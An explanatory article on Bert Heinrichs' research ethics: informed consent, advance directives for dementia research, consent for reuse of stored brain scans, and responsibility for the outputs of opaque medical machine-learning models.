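# Bert Heinrichs on responsibility in AI and neuroscience research

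## Who Heinrichs is and the research ethics he started from

Bert Heinrichs is a philosopher who works on research ethics, including what scientists may do to people in order to learn something and who is responsible when they do it. He is professor of ethics and applied ethics at the University of Bonn and leads the group "Neuroethics and Ethics of AI" at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large public research centre west of Cologne. Neuroethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with research and technology involving the human brain. Until about 2019, Heinrichs wrote mostly on medical experiments, informed consent and ethics committees. Since then he has also written on machine learning, mainly in medicine and brain research. He has never published a single theory of responsible AI research, so readers have to piece his view together from papers on narrower subjects, some of them co-written.

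The University of Bonn's staff page *Prof. Dr. Bert Heinrichs* lists him at the university's Institute for Science and Ethics and at Jülich's institute for "Brain and Behaviour". He came to brain research from bioethics. In 2006 he was at the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences in Bonn, and by 2019 he belonged to a Jülich institute for "Ethics in the Neurosciences". Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, a colleague at Jülich, also works on ethics. IxTheo's library record *Heinrichs, Jan-Hendrik 1975-* lists his fields as the methods of ethics, moral epistemology and the philosophy of neuroscience. The two have published together on whether brain imaging could ever amount to mind reading, so the surname alone can mislead in this literature.

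The group describes two tasks on its Forschungszentrum Jülich page, *Neuroethics and Ethics in AI*. First, it studies ethical problems within neuroscience, asking how established principles apply and whether researchers need new ones. Second, it wants a framework that would guarantee the ethically acceptable use of new technologies. AI belongs to both tasks, since neuroscientists use it to analyse brain data and companies or clinics may later use the results. The group coordinates three externally funded projects. FRAIM works on an ethical framework for AI in neuromedicine, and AI-PHCA on AI-based health care for children and adolescents. DUMFE covers the misuse of research results and dual use, where research with a good purpose can also be used to cause harm.

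The publication lists on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, show how his work extended from research ethics to AI. In 2005 he asked whether there is a right to medical research, and in 2006 he published a book on human experiments. Over the next decade he wrote on research with minors, the use of case studies in ethics and Kant's applied moral philosophy. He also took part in a 2016 study of how much participants in dementia research understood of the information they received. In 2019 he returned to the older themes with two papers, one revising the theory of informed consent and one on ethics committees. The first of his main papers on machine learning dates from 2020. His wider work on AI includes a paper on whether automated decision-making worsens discrimination, for which he developed his own definition of discrimination.

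### Why research on people needs its own justification

A doctor who prescribes a drug and a researcher who gives the same drug to a volunteer both expose someone to risk. The patient accepts the risk of side effects for the sake of his own recovery, while the volunteer, who may be healthy, accepts it so that other people can have better treatment later. The usual defence of medical risk, that it is in the patient's own interest, is therefore unavailable for such research, or applies less fully. The German term for such research in bioethics is *fremdnützig*, roughly "of use to others". Hübner, in *Gibt es eine Pflicht zur medizinischen Forschung?*, counts principles for it, and for research on people who cannot consent, among the long-standing concerns of the field.

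In practice the line between treatment and research is blurry. A patient in a drug trial may well benefit from the drug. A 2006 article listed among Heinrichs' works deals with a hard case, the first attempt to use gene therapy to treat Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, an inherited immune defect that appears in early childhood. A doctor who tries an untested and risky therapy hopes to save the child, and also learns something relevant to treating the next one. The article's title proposes a "controlled individual treatment attempt" as a new instrument for such first uses. *Delimiting the concept of research*, which appeared a year later, takes up the general question of which activities count as research, and concludes that this depends on both how people carry out an activity and the function it serves. The question matters in practice because the special rules for research apply only to what counts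 as research.

Three requirements are central to those rules. One is informed consent, which is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe a person's rights, given after that person has learned what matters about it. For example, consent makes drawing blood a routine procedure rather than an assault. DRZE's *Informed consent*, a reference page from the Bonn centre where Heinrichs used to work, calls consent a basic principle of research ethics and notes two continuing disputes, over what conditions a person must meet to give it and which actions a person can consent to at all. Heinrichs later argued for a different theory of what happens when someone consents, which treats consent as a form of communication.

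The second requirement is risk assessment, which is necessary even when participants consent. People agree to dangerous things out of trust, because they need the money, or because they have misread a form. Someone else therefore has to judge whether the risks and burdens are tolerable given what researchers could learn from the study. The third requirement is fair selection of participants. A study with willing volunteers and modest risks can still be unjust, for instance if researchers recruit only poor people to test a drug that only rich people will be able to buy.

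All three appear in Heinrichs' 2019 chapter on ethics committees, which review research projects on human subjects before they begin. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a committee should check how researchers inform participants and obtain their consent, estimate the risks and burdens, and ensure justice in recruitment and selection. He thinks protecting participants is so central to the committees' work that he would rename them to reflect it.

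Not doing research can also harm patients, who go on suffering from a disease nobody has studied. Heinrichs' 2005 article approaches this through rights. He calls it widely accepted that scientists have a negative right to do research, which means that others may not stop them as long as the scientists respect other people's basic liberties. He finds it far less clear whether anyone has a positive claim *to* research, which future patients might raise as a kind of welfare right. If such a claim exists, banning a study is not automatically the cautious choice.

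### The 2006 book and the handbook article

In *Forschung am Menschen* ("Research on Human Beings"), Heinrichs (2006) asks when it is ethically defensible to use people as subjects in biomedical experiments. He develops a general ethical framework and then applies it to three controversies: research with minors, randomized clinical trials, and research in developing countries.

They are good tests because each challenges the requirements above in a different way. Young children cannot give informed consent. Their parents can agree to a treatment because it is good for the child, but it is much less clear that they may agree to a risk the child runs for the benefit of other children. Yet if nobody tests medicines on children, doctors will go on prescribing them drugs whose effects at that age are unknown. Heinrichs kept returning to this problem. He co-edited a volume on research with minors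 around 2010, and the title of a 2015 article raises the question of whether taking part might be "a duty of solidarity".

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign participants to receive either the new treatment or the standard one or a placebo. Randomization makes the two groups comparable, so a difference in outcome most likely comes from the treatment. It also means that doctors, who normally choose what is best for each patient, leave the choice to chance. A common defence is that experts do not yet know which treatment is better, so doctors do not knowingly give anyone the worse one. This defence is strong at the start of a trial but weakens as results come in.

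Research in developing countries mainly makes it harder to select participants fairly, though it also weakens consent. A company from a rich country may find participants quickly in a place where joining the study is the only way to see a doctor. Even if they agree and are better off for it, the company may have taken advantage of them, and it may owe them or their community access to the drug afterwards.

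The publisher quotes a 2007 review in the *Zeitschrift für medizinische Ethik* that praises Heinrichs for combining existing arguments and new ideas of his own into a coherent whole that is also usable in practice. Publishers choose favourable quotations, but this one fits the design of the book, in which he tests the theory on cases. Heinrichs was also wary of deriving everything from one formula. In a 2010 article he addressed the dispute over "principlism", the approach of the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who use several principles side by side (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, justice). Their critics want a single supreme principle. Heinrichs proposed a "third way" committed to neither position.

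His article on research ethics for a German reference work, *Handbuch Angewandte Ethik* (Neuhäuser, Raters and Stoecker, 2023), has a wider scope. It defines research ethics as the part of applied ethics that deals with the ethical problems of research and science, and divides it into three areas. One covers the principles and norms that apply to all scientists as scientists, such as the ban on inventing data. Another covers the methods scientists use, and seems to include experiments on human beings. The division is useful here because a study that trains a computer model on brain scans can go wrong in either area. The team may report the model's accuracy dishonestly, or it may report everything correctly but use scans it should not have used.

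### How a brain scan becomes a prediction

The neuroscientist Simon Eickhoff, who works at Jülich and Düsseldorf, is Heinrichs' most important co-author on machine learning. Heinrichs and Eickhoff explain in *Your evidence?* (2020) that nearly all medical applications use supervised learning. Researchers start with scans of many people whose diagnosis they already know. Software turns each scan into a list of numbers called "features", such as the volume of a brain region, the thickness of the cortex at some point, or how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together while the person lies at rest. A learning algorithm then looks for a pattern that connects the features to the known diagnoses, which are called "labels".

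In the simplest case the pattern is a weighted sum. If a person's features are x₁ to xₙ, the model computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and training consists in finding weights w and a constant b that give patients high scores and healthy people low ones. For a new person, the researchers extract the same features, apply the same weights and see whether the score lies above a threshold. If it does, the model classifies that person as a patient. Other algorithms work differently. A nearest-neighbour method finds the scans in the training set that most resemble the new one and assigns whichever label is most common among them. Deep neural networks pass the data through many layers and may have millions of adjustable numbers, which makes them much harder to inspect.

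To find out how good a model is, researchers have to test it on people whose diagnosis they know but whose data they did not use to train it. In cross-validation, they split one data set into parts, train on some, test on the rest, and rotate. A stricter method is to finish the model and then test it on new data from another site. Heinrichs and Eickhoff reported in 2019 that cross-validation dominated because scanning is expensive and samples were small. They also noted that accuracy tended to fall as samples grew, although more data ought to help, and they took this as a possible sign that the earlier, smaller studies had been too optimistic. At that time, models distinguishing patients from healthy people were rarely more than 80 to 85 percent accurate, except for Alzheimer's disease.

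Suppose a model correctly classifies 85 percent of people with a disorder and 85 percent of people without it, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people, 20 of whom have the disorder. The model will catch 17 of the 20 but also flag 147 of the 980 healthy people, so only about one in ten of those it flags is ill. These figures are invented, but a model that did well in a study with equal numbers of patients and healthy people can be wrong about most of the people it flags when the disorder is rare.

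The labels are a further problem because they are ordinary clinical diagnoses, which Heinrichs and Eickhoff describe as noisy and in some cases highly disputable. The model is also tested against diagnoses of this kind. It therefore learns to agree with doctors, and would score worse if it found the true structure of a disease where doctors had got it wrong. For that reason, they consider talk of "super-human" performance somewhat misleading.

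The same procedure yields a model that predicts personality if the labels are personality scores instead of diagnoses. Helmholtz's *Brain research*, a popular account of Eickhoff's work, opens with the question of whether a brain scan could one day replace the job interview, though it describes early diagnosis of depression and dementia as more likely. In *Neuroimaging-based prediction of mental traits*, Eickhoff and Langner name personnel management, education and criminal law as fields where such predictions could gain influence, and they expect individual, economic and public interests to conflict there.

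All this fits poorly with the kind of research the three requirements assume. In a drug trial, the person who consents also takes the drug and bears the risk. With a predictive model, these can be different people. The data may come from someone who was scanned years ago for another study, while the prediction is given to someone who never took part in any research.

The first issue is who agreed to the use of the data. Eickhoff (2021) observes in *Machine learning for psychiatry* that most studies in his field are proofs of concept on data collected earlier, often from repositories of scans that many research teams share. A volunteer who agreed to a memory study in 2012 could hardly have known that the scan would help train a predictor of depression.

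Somebody also has to answer for the prediction. When a doctor gets a diagnosis wrong, colleagues can review her evidence and judge whether she was careless. If the diagnosis came from a model whose workings nobody can follow, they may have no such evidence to review. Heinrichs and Eickhoff call outputs that nobody answers for in this way "inferential vagrants".

Ethics committees developed around experiments on people's bodies, and they review a study before it begins. A project that only reuses stored brain scans requires no new ones. The most worrying harm, perhaps an employer screening applicants with a trait predictor, would come years after the review and affect people who were never subjects in the study.

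## Consent and the use of brain data

If a volunteer joined a memory study in 2012, whether she has agreed to what researchers do with her scan today depends on what consent is and how much she had to understand to give it. Heinrichs set out his answer in *Myth or Magic?* (2019). He starts from the long-standing problem that research participants regularly fail to repeat what researchers told them. Many critics therefore call informed consent a myth. The charge appears as early as 1989, in the title of the *Journal of Medical Ethics* article *The myth of informed consent*.

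Some argue that consent is valid only if the participant understands the information, that participants regularly do not understand it, and that much of the consent behind medical research is therefore invalid. One could respond by explaining the information better, with shorter forms or a quiz before participants sign. Heinrichs thinks that attempts to repair the practice often rest on a flawed idea of consent, and he instead disputes the premise that valid consent requires understanding.

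### What A allows B to do

When a volunteer consents to something that touches on one of her rights, such as having her head scanned, she gives the researcher the right to do it, usually for a limited time. Heinrichs classes this as a "declarative speech act", a term from the philosophers John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken for utterances that bring about what they state. For example, a chairman closes a meeting by declaring it closed. The "magic" in the title presumably refers to the way a few words can permit an act that would otherwise be wrong.

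A's consent also changes the duties and rights of other people. Once A has consented, a bystander C has neither a duty nor a right to stop B. In *Advance research directives*, Heinrichs (2021) repeats the earlier article's point that C would infringe a right of A by interfering, because A has allowed B to φ.

Such an act can fail, because not everyone can consent to everything, or to everyone, and validity depends partly on the relationship between A and B. They also need a shared understanding of what φ means for A, "but not necessarily a shared understanding of φ itself". A volunteer for an MRI scan should know that she will lie still in a narrow, noisy tube, that metal in her body could injure her, and that the images may show a tumour nobody was looking for. She does not need to know how the scanner makes an image or which statistics the team will use.

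How far this answers the critics depends on what participants forget. Their consent may still be valid if they forget the study's design, but even on Heinrichs' theory it fails if they forget the risks. A patient in a randomized trial who believes her doctor chose the drug for her has misunderstood something that matters to her own treatment, and no speech-act theory of consent can make up for that misunderstanding.

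Funding is a harder case, because many people would want to know who pays for a scan even though it makes no difference to what the scan does to the volunteer. Heinrichs can allow for this, since a sponsor's interests are relevant to who the researcher is and whether the volunteer has reason to trust them. His theory gives less weight than the usual view to information about the procedure and more to information about the person who carries it out.

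### Agreeing in advance to research on dementia

People with advanced dementia cannot consent to research, but research on the condition needs them as participants. One way to address this is an advance research directive, in which a person who is still competent agrees in writing to take part in research after losing that competence. The 2021 paper examines whether such an agreement can count as proper consent.

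The difficulty is how little a person can know about a future study when she signs a directive. Heinrichs adopts Scholten and colleagues' distinction between token disclosure, which means telling a participant the details of the specific study, and type disclosure, which means telling her only the general aims, methods, risks and burdens of a kind of study. Because dementia develops over years, a person may sign a directive long before researchers design the trial, so directives have to rely on type disclosure. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on human beings, requires researchers to tell competent adults far more: the study's aims, methods, funding, conflicts of interest, institutional ties, benefits, risks, discomfort and what happens after it ends.

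If consent improves with every detail the participant understands, type disclosure by definition produces inferior consent. A defender of directives then has to argue that inferior consent is enough for people with dementia, who need more protection than most, even though nobody would accept it from a healthy student. Heinrichs calls this a double standard and finds it "plainly unconvincing" without a separate justification.

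Heinrichs avoids the double standard by denying that there is any fixed list of things a researcher must disclose. He thinks the right amount depends on the study, its risks and burdens, and the relationship between the people involved, so limited disclosure can sometimes be right and full disclosure can sometimes be wrong. He concludes that there can be no double standard because there is no general standard. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, which he cites, also hold that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

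Even without a general standard, it needs an explanation why a patient may be told less than a student. Heinrichs explains this by the setting. He imagines a family doctor who brings up research at ordinary check-ups once a patient reaches a certain age, returns to it over the years, mentions current studies as examples and writes down what the patient thinks. By the time she signs a directive, the notes show in some detail what she is willing to do. The argument depends mostly on those conversations, and none would have come before a directive that a stranger hands over at the hospital desk.

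Involving the family doctor creates a new problem, however, because she will not do the research. A gives consent to a particular B, and might well allow B to do something that she would not allow C to do. Heinrichs therefore thinks it is a mistake to leave B unspecified until later. If the patient and doctor draw up the directive alone, it becomes evidence for a relative or guardian who decides later, and the patient herself has not consented to the research. Listing the institutions she likes and dislikes would not solve this. The doctor's role is only to bring the patient together with a representative of the future research, who has to agree on the directive with the patient. The representative could be someone a research institution designates or a contact a patient organisation arranges.

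This is a sensible compromise, though it stretches the theory. The representative may have retired by the time the study begins, and the patient will never have met the person who draws her blood. B is now an institution, whose character can change in ten years. Heinrichs requires only that the patient have "some idea" who will be involved and accept this.

### Whether people want directives, and what could go wrong

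The evidence Heinrichs reviews shows little demand for research directives. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health gave a document about advance directives to every adult admitted to its clinical centre over six months. Only 11 percent completed a research directive, and 13 percent of those who stated a preference did not want to take part in future research. In a Canadian study, 80.9 percent had voiced preferences about health care but only 19.5 percent about research. These figures are evidence against giving people a form without further support, but they don't show whether repeated conversations with a doctor would work better.

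When Stocking and colleagues interviewed 149 dementia patients and their relatives, 82.9 percent of the patients were willing to leave future decisions about research to a relative. This finding is more awkward for Heinrichs, whose theory assumes that a person's own consent is always morally preferable to consent by proxy. Many patients seem content to choose a relative and let that relative decide about the study, which is also a way of deciding for oneself. In 13 interviews, Dutch dementia researchers said they expected a relative's refusal to override a directive in practice.

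One of several objections Heinrichs considers is that some researchers, if allowed to disclose less, will abuse this to recruit patients more easily. He replies that less disclosure brings more responsibility, because it is acceptable only within an established relationship and with the research institution involved. This reply works as long as someone enforces both conditions. He concedes in a footnote that some health systems may not have such relationships, and that his model may be unworkable there.

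Heinrichs is more convincing on verification. Years of consultation notes are better evidence of what a patient wanted than a single signature, and they can also protect researchers against false accusations. The patient can still refuse. If someone with late-stage Alzheimer's shows severe discomfort during a study she once agreed to, Heinrichs counts this as dissent and in most cases as sufficient reason to withdraw her. He would also allow an independent trustee to watch over her interests.

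Heinrichs says that healthy volunteers keep their right to full information under flexible standards and may also waive it. In his view, if a volunteer asks for type disclosure and declines an offer of the details, that should be enough. The 2013 declaration did not provide for this. The waiver cannot justify a future dementia patient's directive, because she signs it before the details exist and nobody can offer them to her.

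Heinrichs leaves open how widely this should apply. A cautious version would cover studies that may benefit the participant, and other studies only if their risks and burdens are minimal. But he also thinks such a general limit fits badly with judging each case by its context.

### What a scan can reveal

How much a volunteer has to understand about a scan depends on what others can learn from it. *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) sets out conditions for calling an experiment mind reading. Researchers must discern mental content by predicting some property of the experimental situation. During testing, the predicting algorithm may use only neural data, and it may not exploit words or other conventional symbols that the subject produces on purpose. In the paper's modest test case, people look at pictures of faces and houses, and a model trained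 on their brain activity later identifies which kind they are looking at in over 90 percent of trials. This meets the conditions, so by the paper's definition mind reading has existed for about twenty years.

The improvements since then have been a matter of degree. Models draw finer distinctions, cope with data less like their training data, and depend less on the stimulus or on what the researchers already know. Rathkopf and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants wore cameras around their necks for three weeks. Weeks later, researchers could tell almost perfectly from brain activity whether a photograph showed a participant's own experiences or came from someone else's camera. In another experiment, a model trained on brain data from blind people recognised categories of sounds that sighted people were hearing, so one person's data can help to read another person's mind.

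The authors doubt that the public's fascination comes mainly from fear for privacy. They point out that people volunteer for these experiments and that scanners are too cumbersome for covert use. Both points are true of the scan itself, but neither protects volunteers once their images are on a server, where another team can analyse them without the volunteers' knowledge. The experiments in the paper also concern what someone sees, remembers or thinks at the time, while a model of personality estimates traits that last for years.

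### A stored scan and a model of personality

PhilPeople's list of Heinrichs' publications, which may be incomplete, includes no title on biobanks or broad consent (agreeing once to many future uses of one's data or tissue). Any claim about what his theory implies for stored scans is therefore an inference from his other work.

In the earlier example of the 2012 volunteer, she is A, the memory laboratory is B, and φ is scanning her brain and analysing the images to study memory. The laboratory puts her scan in a shared repository. Years later, a group in another country downloads it with thousands of others and trains a model on them to predict how anxious or conscientious a person is.

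Nobody could have told the participant about the algorithm in 2012, and Heinrichs' theory doesn't require that anyone did. Whether the group uses a weighted sum or a deep network makes no difference to her. A form that described the storage, the kind of research and the possible effects on her could have been enough, even without any details of method. To this extent, broad consent is easier to defend under his theory than under the usual view, under which every missing detail counts against it.

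Training a model may not affect the participant at all if her scan only helps to set the model's weights and nobody can trace it back to her. But if someone later runs the finished model on her own scan and passes the result to an employer, she faces a consequence that no memory study involves. Eickhoff and Langner anticipated this problem. They observe that an interview or questionnaire mostly serves its original purpose, whereas a brain scan can later be analysed with models that were "not yet thinkable" when it was taken. Their deliberately fictional example is a medical scan reused to assess a person's tendency to violence or political extremism.

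They also describe an insurer that trains a model on its clients' data, with consent, to predict illness. Hardly anyone would object if it used the predictions for preventive care, but it could also use them to cancel policies. The analysis is the same in both cases, but the effects on clients are very different, and that difference is what matters on Heinrichs' theory. Clients who agreed to the model for preventive care did not thereby agree to lose their cover.

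B, the party to whom consent is given, also raises a problem, since the volunteer dealt with the memory laboratory and has never heard of the group abroad. If a dementia directive cannot leave B blank, it is hard to see why a repository's form could do so by allowing use by "other researchers". Heinrichs's proposed solution for dementia suggests that the volunteer could consent to the repository itself, provided that someone represents it when she signs, and that it tells her whom it will admit and keeps to that. She might accept universities and refuse companies. *Consent as a compositional act*, a 2024 analysis, likewise treats specific agents as a basic element of consent and applies this to the storage and use of data.

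Heinrichs's safeguards for dementia patients work less well for stored brain data. A patient can show discomfort by pushing the researcher's hand away, but a volunteer whose scan is reused has to find out about the new use before she can object to it. Even if the repository then deletes her scan, a model already trained on it will remain. It would make more sense to ask for her consent again whenever the possible consequences for her change, but not when only the method changes.

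A volunteer's consent covers only her own rights, however good that consent is. It gives nobody permission to use a model trained on her data on a job applicant. According to an article that The Hastings Center summarises, predictions from brain data can become self-fulfilling. The article also raises the question of whether it is just to trust a scan over what people say about themselves. The volunteer cannot accept these harms on the applicant's behalf.

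All this slows data sharing. Heinrichs has reason to want it fast, because pooling scans from many sites is the obvious remedy for the small samples that worried him and Eickhoff. Broad consent to a well-run repository would allow most of that pooling. Letting anyone who ticks a box download the scans would be faster, but it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people must know, at least roughly, to whom they are giving consent.

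### Whether a good purpose can replace consent

Research might help many people even when asking for consent again is impossible. Heinrichs comes closest to addressing this case in a paper on social media, *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* (Halsband and Heinrichs 2022). The paper discusses the algorithms that Facebook has used since 2017 to find users at risk of suicide from their posts. Facebook sends these users helpline numbers and alerts local emergency services if an attempt seems imminent.

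They compare this with two invented cases. Alice meets Bob, who is about to jump from a deserted bridge. She has to help, since his life is in danger, she is the only person there, and talking to him would be only a small burden. Dave runs a company that monitors bridges for damage, and on his screen he sees Carol climb over the railing. He must call the emergency services, but he need not set up his own rescue service. The authors suspect that he would be overdoing it if he installed better cameras, had staff watch them day and night and drove out to people himself. Unlike rescue workers, Dave has no training and no duty of confidentiality.

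Facebook is in Dave's position but has far more intimate information. Halsband and Heinrichs conclude that it has no duty to search for suicidal users and that good intentions do not by themselves entitle it to do so. They think that users' acceptance of the terms and conditions does not make every use of their data unproblematic. They would allow the searches if independent experts can check how well the algorithms work, including for minorities, and if everyone involved keeps the results confidential. They do not favor prohibition either. Data protection rules kept the tool out of the European Union, and they find public inaction unacceptable given how many people die by suicide.

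So benefit can justify some analysis to which users have not specifically agreed, but this reasoning does not easily extend to the stored scan. Suicide prevention overrides a person's wishes for her own sake, when illness has probably impaired her judgement. A personality model does not benefit the volunteer, whose judgement is unimpaired. If a company needs outside checks and strict confidentiality before it may try to save its users' lives, a research group should need at least as much before it uses her scan to benefit others.

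Some researchers take a stricter position. One team built a classifier from Twitter posts to make autism screening affordable where people have little access to diagnosis. In a 2024 *Addendum* to their study, they report that they had not obtained explicit consent and had deleted all the data and models. They feared that insurers, colleges or governments could use such models for profiling.

### The rules on reuse

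In 2021, Heinrichs criticized the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki. The World Medical Association revised the declaration in October 2024, and the new text calls for consent to the "foreseeable secondary use" of identifiable data. For storage with many indefinite uses, it refers to the association's 2016 Declaration of Taipei on health databases and biobanks, which permits consent without a description of each later study. However, people must learn about the database's purpose, risks, governance and access rules. These conditions are close to what Heinrichs' theory would require, especially on access, because the access rules determine who B can be. The German Ethics Council took a similar approach in 2010, when it proposed a legal duty of secrecy for biobanks.

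These declarations have limited force. In *Rahmenbedingungen einer Forschungsethik der datenintensiven medizinischen Forschung*, Wiesing and Funer (2024) point out that they bind the World Medical Association's national members, most of which cannot punish anyone. Many people who do data-intensive medical research are also not doctors. Wiesing and Funer see no compelling argument so far for new ethical norms in this field, and think the task is to apply the existing ones.

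Legislators have relied less on consent. Germany's Health Data Use Act, in force since March 2024, allows hospitals and practices to use their own patients' treatment data for research without asking each patient, though they generally may not pass personal data on to others. The European Health Data Space, which the European Union adopted in 2025, goes further. Mostly from 2029, public bodies will decide who may use health data from across the Union, and people can opt out. The regulation forbids using the data to decide on job offers or to exclude someone from insurance, so it rules out the worst outcomes for the volunteer. But a patient who never opts out because she has never heard of the scheme has not communicated anything. On Heinrichs' theory she has therefore not consented, and the reuse of her data needs some other justification.

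## Who answers for the output of an opaque model

Even if all the volunteers agreed to the use of their scans, someone has to answer for what the model outputs about the next patient. Heinrichs and Eickhoff address this in *Your evidence?*, which appeared online in 2019 and takes its title from a Harry Potter film. Harry blames a fellow pupil for a curse, Professor Snape asks for his evidence, and Harry replies that he just knows. A doctor who has only a model's output is in the same position when her patient asks how she knows.

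### Why an assertion needs someone behind it

The argument starts from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's account of what people do when they assert something. A doctor who tells a patient that he has Parkinson's disease allows others to use that claim as a premise, so a colleague may prescribe a drug because of it. The doctor also takes on a duty to justify the claim if someone challenges it. Brandom calls this practice giving and asking for reasons.

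The next premise is that many models have what philosophers call epistemic opacity, meaning that the steps from input to output matter for judging the output, but nobody can readily inspect them. If a patient doubts a doctor's claim, the doctor can add evidence, weaken the claim or withdraw it. An opaque model can do none of this, and Heinrichs and Eickhoff describe its outputs as "take it or leave it".

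The model cannot supply reasons for its output, because it cannot take on a duty to justify anything. The physician cannot either, since she does not know how the output came about. The programmer chose the learning procedure, but she neither designed in detail nor foresaw what training produced. If none of them can answer for the output, it is an inferential vagrant, which looks like a premise for further reasoning but has nobody to justify it.

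Opacity also gets in the way of understanding. People ask for evidence partly to find out how certain a claim is and partly to make sense of it, which is why they ask even when they fully trust the speaker. Heinrichs and Eickhoff adopt the epistemologist Christoph Kelp's view of understanding as well-connected knowledge. On this view, understanding something means knowing truths about it and how they are related, so understanding comes in degrees. Someone who knows that a liquid is acidic and that the litmus paper turned red understands more once she knows that the acid caused the change.

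A doctor can try to interpret the model, by learning which features it uses and how it weights and combines them, or a single result, by learning what in the patient's data led to it. Both are easy with a weighted sum, where the weights w₁ to wₙ describe the model and the product wᵢxᵢ is the amount feature i added to the patient's score. For deep networks, saliency maps mark the parts of an image that influenced the output. Heinrichs and Eickhoff think these maps help only a little, because they usually don't show how the marked parts combined to produce the decision.

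### A high-risk score that nothing else supports

In the paper's main example, a model indicates that a patient is at high risk of Parkinson's disease. The doctor also has MRI scans, laboratory results and the patient's history, and she knows how these relate to each other, since a certain history leads her to expect certain findings. She does not know how the model's output relates to any of them. If the scans, laboratory results and history show no sign of the disease, she has to work out whether they really conflict with the model's output, whether some interpretation reconciles them, and if not, which one is probably wrong.

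It may seem that the model's track record is all she needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is right about 85 percent of people who will develop the disease and 85 percent of those who will not, and that the other evidence leaves her thinking the risk is 5 percent. Bayes' rule then gives

P(disease | high score) = (0.85 × 0.05) / (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) ≈ 0.23

and she should raise her estimate from 5 to about 23 percent. But this assumes that the model is just as accurate in people with normal-looking scans and unremarkable histories as in everyone else. If it mostly picks up what a radiologist would also see, a high score for a patient whose scan looks normal is probably a mistake. If it responds to a pattern too subtle for any radiologist, the normal reading hardly counts against it. An overall accuracy of 85 percent is compatible with both.

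Heinrichs and Eickhoff slightly overstate the case when they conclude that a model's output cannot be fully evaluated without interpretability. Researchers could follow patients for whom the model and the clinical evidence disagreed and count how often the model was right. The doctor could then use that rate to weigh the conflict without knowing how the model works. For a slow brain disease, this would take many years and more patients than most studies have, so the doctor will rarely have that rate.

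### Gap or collaboration

An opaque model also makes it harder to judge a doctor after a misdiagnosis. If she followed the model against expert consensus, it is unclear whether the model's good record excuses her. Heinrichs and Eickhoff write that excusing her seems to shift responsibility to the algorithm, which they find problematic.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for such situations in 2004. He argued that people have too little control over what a learning system does to be fairly held responsible for it, and that our existing concepts of responsibility cannot close the gap. Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that these systems act together with the people who supervise them. On his view, people therefore remain responsible, and the difficulty is in determining which people.

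Heinrichs and Eickhoff, like Nyholm, want a human being to remain in charge, and they expect that machine learning will not replace physicians even in the distant future. But they agree with Matthias that the usual way of assigning responsibility fails when the system is a black box. They think opaque design causes this gap and better design could close it.

Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, Bert Heinrichs's colleague at Jülich, thinks much of the trouble comes from the word "responsibility", which covers having to give reasons, deserving blame, owing compensation and having duties. After a misdiagnosis, one can ask separately whether the doctor was negligent, whether the hospital should have bought the software and whether the manufacturer must pay, and he expects each question to have an answer. In his view, a responsibility gap appears only if people treat the software as a sort of agent and then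 notice that it cannot bear responsibility. This approach works well for compensation, which a legislature can assign to someone, but it is less help to the patient with the unexplained Parkinson's score, who wants to know why he should believe it.

Heinrichs also doubts that explainable AI can supply reasons at all, because an account of how inputs led to an output gives causes, while a justification appeals to shared norms. In medicine, though, a causal account often comes close to a justification. If a doctor learns that a high score came from tissue loss in a region that Parkinson's is known to damage, she has a reason she can state and defend.

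### What developers and doctors owe

Heinrichs and Eickhoff think it would be unreasonable not to use medical AI systems that become highly reliable, but they place demands on the people who build and use them. Because small samples and cross-validation can make a model look more accurate than it is, they want developers to test finished models on data from other sites. Models were only modestly accurate in 2019, so they considered fully automated decisions in brain medicine unlikely in the near future. Those accuracies are specific to that time, but the warning about methods still applies. A 2025 study, *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife*, describes machine learning in clinical psychology and psychiatry as "still in its infancy", with many studies still using poor methods.

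Heinrichs and Eickhoff want doctors to receive results in a form like a laboratory report. For a patient with suspected Parkinson's, the report would list scores or probabilities for Parkinson's, depression, Alzheimer's and other disorders, along with the model's accuracy in well-conducted tests. The doctor would weigh these against the patient's history and her own examination. Heinrichs and Eickhoff acknowledge that this only shifts the need for an explanation from the patient to the doctor.

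Finally, regulators should approve only medical algorithms that include elements of explainability. The paper admits that deciding how much explainability is enough will be difficult, and calls for studies of what kinds of opacity people accept. Patients may tolerate more opacity when the diagnosis leads to a daily pill than when it leads to major surgery.

### Tests that doctors cannot fully explain

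Doctors already rely on blood tests whose chemistry many of them could not explain. Heinrichs and Eickhoff reply that most patients don't want to hear about the chemistry but are reassured that their doctor understands it, and would be irritated to learn that she had no clue how the test works or why it matters for their disease. This describes patients fairly, but it sets a standard that medicine does not always meet. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades because it worked in trials, although its mechanism remained unclear.

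Human judgement can be opaque too. Heinrichs and Eickhoff mention expert intuition as a useful comparison. In *Prediction and explainability in AI*, Raz, Heinrichs and colleagues (2024) respond to recent suggestions that explainability is overrated because human experts cannot guarantee it either. They find that there is no longer any agreement on how to balance prediction against explanation, and suggest that the positions partly reflect which profession claims authority over the question. They also see a growing gap between the calls for explainability from regulators and ethicists and the way AI is designed and used. By 2024, then, Heinrichs was presenting the demand for explainability he had made in 2019 as one side of an open dispute.

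A more direct challenge comes from Sparrow and Flenady (2025), who accept Brandom's premises. In *The Testimony Gap*, they agree that machines cannot assert anything, and acknowledge that Heinrichs discussed some of the same issues in a 2021 paper with Knell. They use Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot does not know what follows from being red, but a person who has watched it for long enough can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, and assert this on her own account. Similarly, someone with a record of sound judgement may vouch for a model because she has observed its reliability over time, even without a complete explanation of how it works.

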